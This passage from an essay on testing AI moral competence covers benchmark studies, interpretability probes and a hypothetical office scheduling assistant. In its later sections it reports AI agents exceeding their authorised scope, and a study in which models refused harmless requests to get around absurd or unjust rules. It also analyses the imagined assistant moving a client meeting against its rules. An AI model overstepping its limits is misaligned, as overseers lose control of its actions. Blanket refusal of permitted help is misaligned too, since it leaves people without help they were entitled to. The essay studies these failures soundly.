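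An assistant that never changes anything about a client's meeting gets the last two of the four versions right. The testers should therefore count a set as passed only if the assistant gets all four right. If it guessed between two options each time, it would have a 1 in 16 chance of passing one set and a 1 in 256 chance of passing two in a row.

This design makes imitation harder but can't rule it out permanently. Once someone publishes the case, later models may train on it, and the testers will need another. If the assistant kept passing new sets, a sceptic would have to say that it was imitating the way a competent person's answers depend on the reasons. Functionalists would see no difference between that and competence, so for them the facsimile problem is only a lack of evidence. Searle would still see a difference, though no test of this kind could detect it.

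May doesn't believe that current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. He says that talk of moral expertise "presumes a capacity that we don't have tests for". If we lack such tests, nobody has yet shown that the capacity is absent either. The case against moral competence in current models rests on signs such as sensitivity to wording, which newer models may not show.

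### Finding the facts that matter

In the clock case, a tester has already done much of the assistant's work by picking out the few facts that matter and leaving out the rest of the week's email. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do worse without this help. Six models and a group of ordinary people analysed short moral cases. They had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, connect them with reasons, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Human judges then compared the answers two at a time and chose the better one on each of these points.

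In the first experiment, 590 judges compared answers to 12 cases that other researchers had published. The second used 586 judges and 12 new cases that, unlike the first set, mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones. To create the new cases, Kilov and colleagues started from an unpublished collection of stories, had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language, and asked an independent moral philosopher to choose the best. They also added answers from professional philosophers.

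Kilov and colleagues report each model's strength as a number β, with the ordinary people's answers set at zero. The chance that a judge prefers the model's answer to the human one is then 1/(1 + e^−β). GPT-4o's β of 0.33 for identifying relevant features in the published cases gives 1/(1 + 0.72), or about 58%. These are the corresponding chances for all six models:

| Model | Published cases | New cases |
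|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |

Four models beat people at identifying what mattered in the familiar cases, but none did in the new ones. Kilov and colleagues conclude that the usual benchmarks may substantially overestimate models' moral reasoning, because the hardest part of it is already done for them.

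The differences are small, though, and the comparison favoured people because Kilov and colleagues picked the best of several human answers for each case but used the first answer from each model. The judges may not have been very discerning. Nearly three-quarters of them typically agreed on the better answer, but if eight judges chose at random, the more popular answer would still get about 64% of the votes on average. The professional philosophers did no better than ordinary people, which could mean that ordinary people reason as well as philosophers or that the judges couldn't tell better reasoning from worse.

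Seth Lazar, one of the study's co-authors, now thinks its dataset was too small. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, he describes a follow-up with 1,000 cases, selected from more than 4,000 that his group had generated. Models listed the relevant features of each case, first in a clean version and then with irrelevant detail, a surrounding chat transcript or a deliberate distraction. Their lists barely changed. The added material did disrupt a very small model's answers, so the test can detect the problem.

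This study provides better evidence than the first and reverses its most discouraging result. But it compares a model's answers with its own earlier answers, so a model that overlooked the same fact both times would still appear consistent. The study also prompted the models to look for something morally relevant, whereas nobody will tell the assistant when one of its routine changes raises a question about consent.

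Listing the right facts also doesn't guarantee consistent judgment. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites work in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Both findings could be true if emotional context changes how a model uses the relevant facts but not which ones it lists. An assistant might note Halden's refusal every time and still give it less weight when Jonas sounds upset.

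### What a verdict can't show

Most researchers have scored models on their verdicts. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated models' ethical competence. Researchers asked for verdicts in all but one of the papers, and in 52 they compared the verdicts with a reference answer, often supplied by paid online workers. They asked models to justify their verdicts in only 33 papers, and tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information in only 3.

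One objection to this practice is that predicting people's judgments differs from reasoning well. Kilov and colleagues compare such prediction to that of a program that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematics questions. The program would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller.

Snoswell and colleagues add that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral questions, so there is often no single right verdict to match. Taking a majority vote doesn't solve this, because a group's majority views can contradict each other even if each member is consistent. Suppose that the assistant may move a meeting only if someone at Halden said yes and that person had the authority to agree:

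| | Someone said yes | That person had authority | The assistant may move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jonas | Yes | No | No |
| The director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts both conditions but rejects what follows from them. A model that matched the majority on every question would therefore get a perfect score on the benchmark while contradicting itself.

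Snoswell and colleagues would instead ask whether a model is reasonable. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them adequately, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. This standard suits the email in which honesty to Halden conflicts with loyalty to the director. It suits the firm's explicit rules less well, since whether the assistant may move an internal meeting has a definite answer, and a wrong answer isn't just another reasonable view. Testers have good reason to keep scoring verdicts on such rules, though they can't tell from a correct verdict why the model gave it.

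A model's justification is evidence of understanding only if it is the model's actual reason, and none of the 69 papers checked this. A researcher could test this by changing the fact that the model cites. Suppose the assistant says it won't move the meeting because Halden's team has a train to catch afterwards. The researcher can add that the train is cancelled and everybody is staying overnight. The assistant should then give a new reason or reconsider how much the move would matter. If it repeats its answer and cites the train again, the train was not its actual reason.

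### Long lists of considerations

Zhu and Lazar argue that the pessimists have underestimated models. They reanalysed MoReBench, a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas for which philosophers wrote detailed marking schemes listing the points a good analysis should cover. Three leading models earned between 68% and 72% of the marks when they analysed a sample of 100 dilemmas. Zhu and Lazar thought this unfair because the philosophers had been asked to write marking schemes, which is a different task. When the models wrote schemes too, theirs covered 84% to 89% of what the philosophers had included.

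They also found that 44% of the human schemes broke the benchmark's requirement that criteria be general. Rewriting those schemes raised the models' original scores by 18.4 points on average, so part of the apparent weakness came from the marking. If a scheme includes the criterion "suggests phoning Halden before noon", an analysis that recommends warning Halden promptly may wrongly lose a mark.

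The result for small models makes the optimistic reading harder to accept. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters covered 81% of the philosophers' points when it wrote a scheme, slightly less than the leading models, but scored 54% when it had to analyse the dilemma. Either this small, rather old model knows nearly as much about morality as the best ones, or writing schemes doesn't measure much of what separates them. Zhu and Lazar say that writing a scheme shows what a model knows, whereas a free analysis shows whether it can organise that knowledge into a sound answer.

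Listing considerations is also what a model that only imitated understanding would do best. It could learn that dilemmas about appointments usually involve trust, fairness and inconvenience without being able to identify which of them decides the case. Longer lists are also more likely to include the points the philosophers raised. In the 100 cases that Zhu and Lazar examined for this, the models' schemes contained 5,748 points that the human schemes lacked, while the human schemes contained 2,542 that the models' lacked. The models' extra points may show breadth, but an assistant that sent Mira forty considerations about Tuesday's meeting would still leave her to judge which ones mattered most.

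### What researchers could learn by looking inside

Answers alone can't show whether a model is imitating, so it is natural to look for the concept inside the model, as researchers did for the board in the Othello model. Suppose researchers train a probe to detect whether an act is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, and the probe is right 95% of the time.

The probe might be detecting that an act is harmful, or that the model is about to refuse, instead of that the act is forbidden. Most forbidden acts in a model's training text are harmful, and developers train models to refuse many of them. To separate these possibilities, the researchers would need to test the probe on acts that are forbidden but harmless, such as recolouring entries after a team leader has banned it, and on acts that are harmful but allowed, such as rescheduling an internal meeting so that Jonas misses his lunch. They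 would also need to alter the state and check that the model's plans change to match.

Even then, the result wouldn't rule out imitation, because a model that only predicts what people write about rules also has to keep track of what the rules forbid, just as a novelist keeps track of the rules of a society she invented. The researchers would have shown that the model represents the act's status, but not that it regards itself as bound by the rule. A sceptic like Searle would also deny that the model's internal state is about prohibition.

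Looking inside a model is more useful for checking a particular justification. If the assistant says that it left the meeting alone because of Halden's plans, researchers could suppress its representation of those plans and see whether it still leaves the meeting alone. That would test whether the cited reason influenced its decision, as competence requires. Lazar also raises the possibility that models' moral judgments depend on internal states that work like emotions. This would interest anyone who agrees with Birch that feeling is central to human norms, though a state can work like an emotion without being felt.

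### From knowing to doing

Lazar distinguishes analytical competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons, from practical competence, the disposition to act on them. Either can occur without the other. His group, like nearly everyone else, has mostly studied analytical competence. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers and found only 2 that put models in interactive situations where one choice leads to another. They think that models understand morality far better than they act on it, and they hope that developers can use this understanding to improve models' behaviour.

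Lazar describes an experiment that shows a modest version of this gap. His group wrote seven versions of each of a set of statements about outcomes, from least to most worth choosing. In the office, the versions might range from moving Halden's meeting by a week, through a day and an hour, to not moving it. Models put such versions in the expected order about 97% of the time. The group then had models choose between each version and 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. The best models scored between 70% and 80% on this measure, while a base model, one without the further training that turns it into an assistant, scored 10%.

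So a model can rank the versions correctly and then make choices that don't fit its ranking. Some of these mismatches may be noise, because with 20 choices per pair, a true 50% preference will often come out at 40% or 60%. Lazar also stresses that these choices aren't meant to predict what models do in real situations. The models were more coherent about statements that his group classified as close to their alignment training, which shapes their values and character, than about other statements. Lazar suspects that the trained character doesn't carry over well to unfamiliar matters, where a model reverts to the base model's incoherent preferences, but his group hasn't tested this.

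A study of practical competence also has to count the times when a model follows a rule it shouldn't. In "Blind Refusal", Lazar's group gave models requests for help getting around rules that were absurd, unjust or illegitimate, or that deserved an exception, where helping would harm nobody. The control cases were requests that a model should refuse. OpenAI's models refused at nearly the same high rate in every condition. xAI's Grok seldom refused and complied with many harmful requests. Claude and Google's Gemini distinguished the cases better, though all the models were too ready to side with the rule.

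Any benchmark of how well agents follow an employer's policies should include cases where the agent ought to act. If testers count only breaches, a scheduling assistant that never moves a meeting gets a perfect score. For example, the assistant might need to move an internal meeting that the policy allows it to move, or book the large room when the ban on booking it applied only during renovations that ended a year ago.

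Testers also need long tasks, because small failure rates add up. If an assistant follows a rule 99% of the time, and each occasion is independent, it has about a 90% chance of getting through 10 occasions without a breach, but only about a 37% chance of getting through 100. An assistant that looks reliable in a short test may therefore break the rule in most of its long jobs.

### Four explanations of a breach

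Some AI agents have already exceeded their authority. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model built for long tasks that had posted something publicly against its instructions. In September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Overstepping a limit doesn't show whether an agent understood it.

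Suppose that Jonas asks the assistant to clear Thursday for an important workshop. Its instructions include the rule about client meetings. After several hours and two hundred steps, it moves Halden's meeting without asking. There are at least four possible explanations:

- It didn't understand the rule. It had no working grasp of what "must not" demands.
- It misread the rule's scope. It thought that Halden had stopped being a client, or that Jonas's request counted as permission.
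- It understood the rule, knew that it applied, and let the workshop outweigh it.
- The rule wasn't active when it acted. It could have stated the rule if asked, but nothing brought the rule to bear on this step.

Asking the assistant afterwards doesn't help much. Models apologise readily, and a fluent account of what went wrong may be as much of a facsimile as any other answer. It is better to rerun the task many times and change one thing at a time:

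| Change | Not understood | Scope misread | Outweighed | Not active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the rule in short, clear cases | Many errors | Few errors | Few errors | Few errors |
| State at the start that Halden is a client and that Jonas can't waive the rule | Little effect | Breaches mostly stop | Little effect | Little effect |
| Make the workshop less important | Little effect | Little effect | Fewer breaches | Little effect |
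| Repeat the rule, in the same words, just before the assistant edits the calendar | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Breaches mostly stop |

Suppose the assistant moves the meeting in 20 of 100 runs, a figure invented for illustration, like those that follow. That number falls to 19 when the instructions clarify the scope, 18 when the workshop matters less, and 3 when the rule is repeated just before the edit. If the assistant also did well on the short cases, the most likely explanation is that the rule wasn't active. But the assistant might have taken the reminder as a sign that somebody was watching. Testers can check this by repeating a different rule at the same point, such as the one about logging changes. If that reduces the breaches just as much, the reminder didn't work by bringing back the rule about clients. A reliable probe for prohibition would be more direct,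 since it could show whether the model represented the move as forbidden at the step when it moved the meeting.

Real breaches may have mixed causes. An employee who badly wants a free Thursday may persuade herself that Halden is no longer a client. Similarly, the value of a task could affect how an agent reads the rule. Testers could check this by asking the agent who counts as a client in two versions of the case, one where a lot depends on the answer and one where nothing does. If the answers differ, the misreading is at least partly motivated.

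### How much each explanation says about understanding

For a functionalist, only the first explanation means that the assistant lacks the concept. An assistant that misread the scope has a false belief about Halden or about Jonas's powers, but it must have the concept of a prohibition to misapply one. An assistant that gave the workshop priority over the rule resembles the experienced employee with her lunch. The inactive rule is the hardest case, because guiding plans is part of a norm's role. The functionalist can say that the assistant had a state that played this role for the first hundred steps and then stopped. That is an unusual kind of partial understanding, since people who forget a rule by the afternoon usually struggle to state it too.

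Brandom would judge the assistant by what it did next. If Mira points out the breach, the assistant should acknowledge it, write to Halden, and treat the matter as binding in later conversations. By doing so, it would take part in the practice even if it had lost track of the rule, just as people do when they forget a promise and make up for it. A misreading of scope would become a dispute between scorekeepers, and the assistant would have to defend its reading of Jonas's request or withdraw it.

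On the reasons view, a misreading may reveal more than the functionalist allows. If the assistant decided that Halden no longer counted as a client without considering that its staff had still set aside the afternoon, it followed the label "client" and not the reason behind it. An assistant that let the workshop outweigh the rule may have missed that the rule excludes reasons such as the firm's convenience, a feature Raz thought essential to obligation. It may also have understood this and ignored it, as people do. Only those who hold that a sincere "ought" always motivates would see a complete lack of motivation as evidence against understanding.

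Searle would reject the choice between the explanations, because three of them credit the assistant with an understanding that he thinks no program has. He could still accept every result in the table as a fact about how the program behaves, and the firm would still need those facts to decide what to do. If the assistant can't handle the rule even in short cases, it needs more training or a different job. If it misreads the rule's scope, it needs clearer definitions. If the rule isn't active when the assistant makes an edit, the firm should add a check at that point. If the assistant knows the rule applies and moves the meeting anyway, definitions and reminders won't help much, and the firm should remove its access to client meetings until somebody has found out why.
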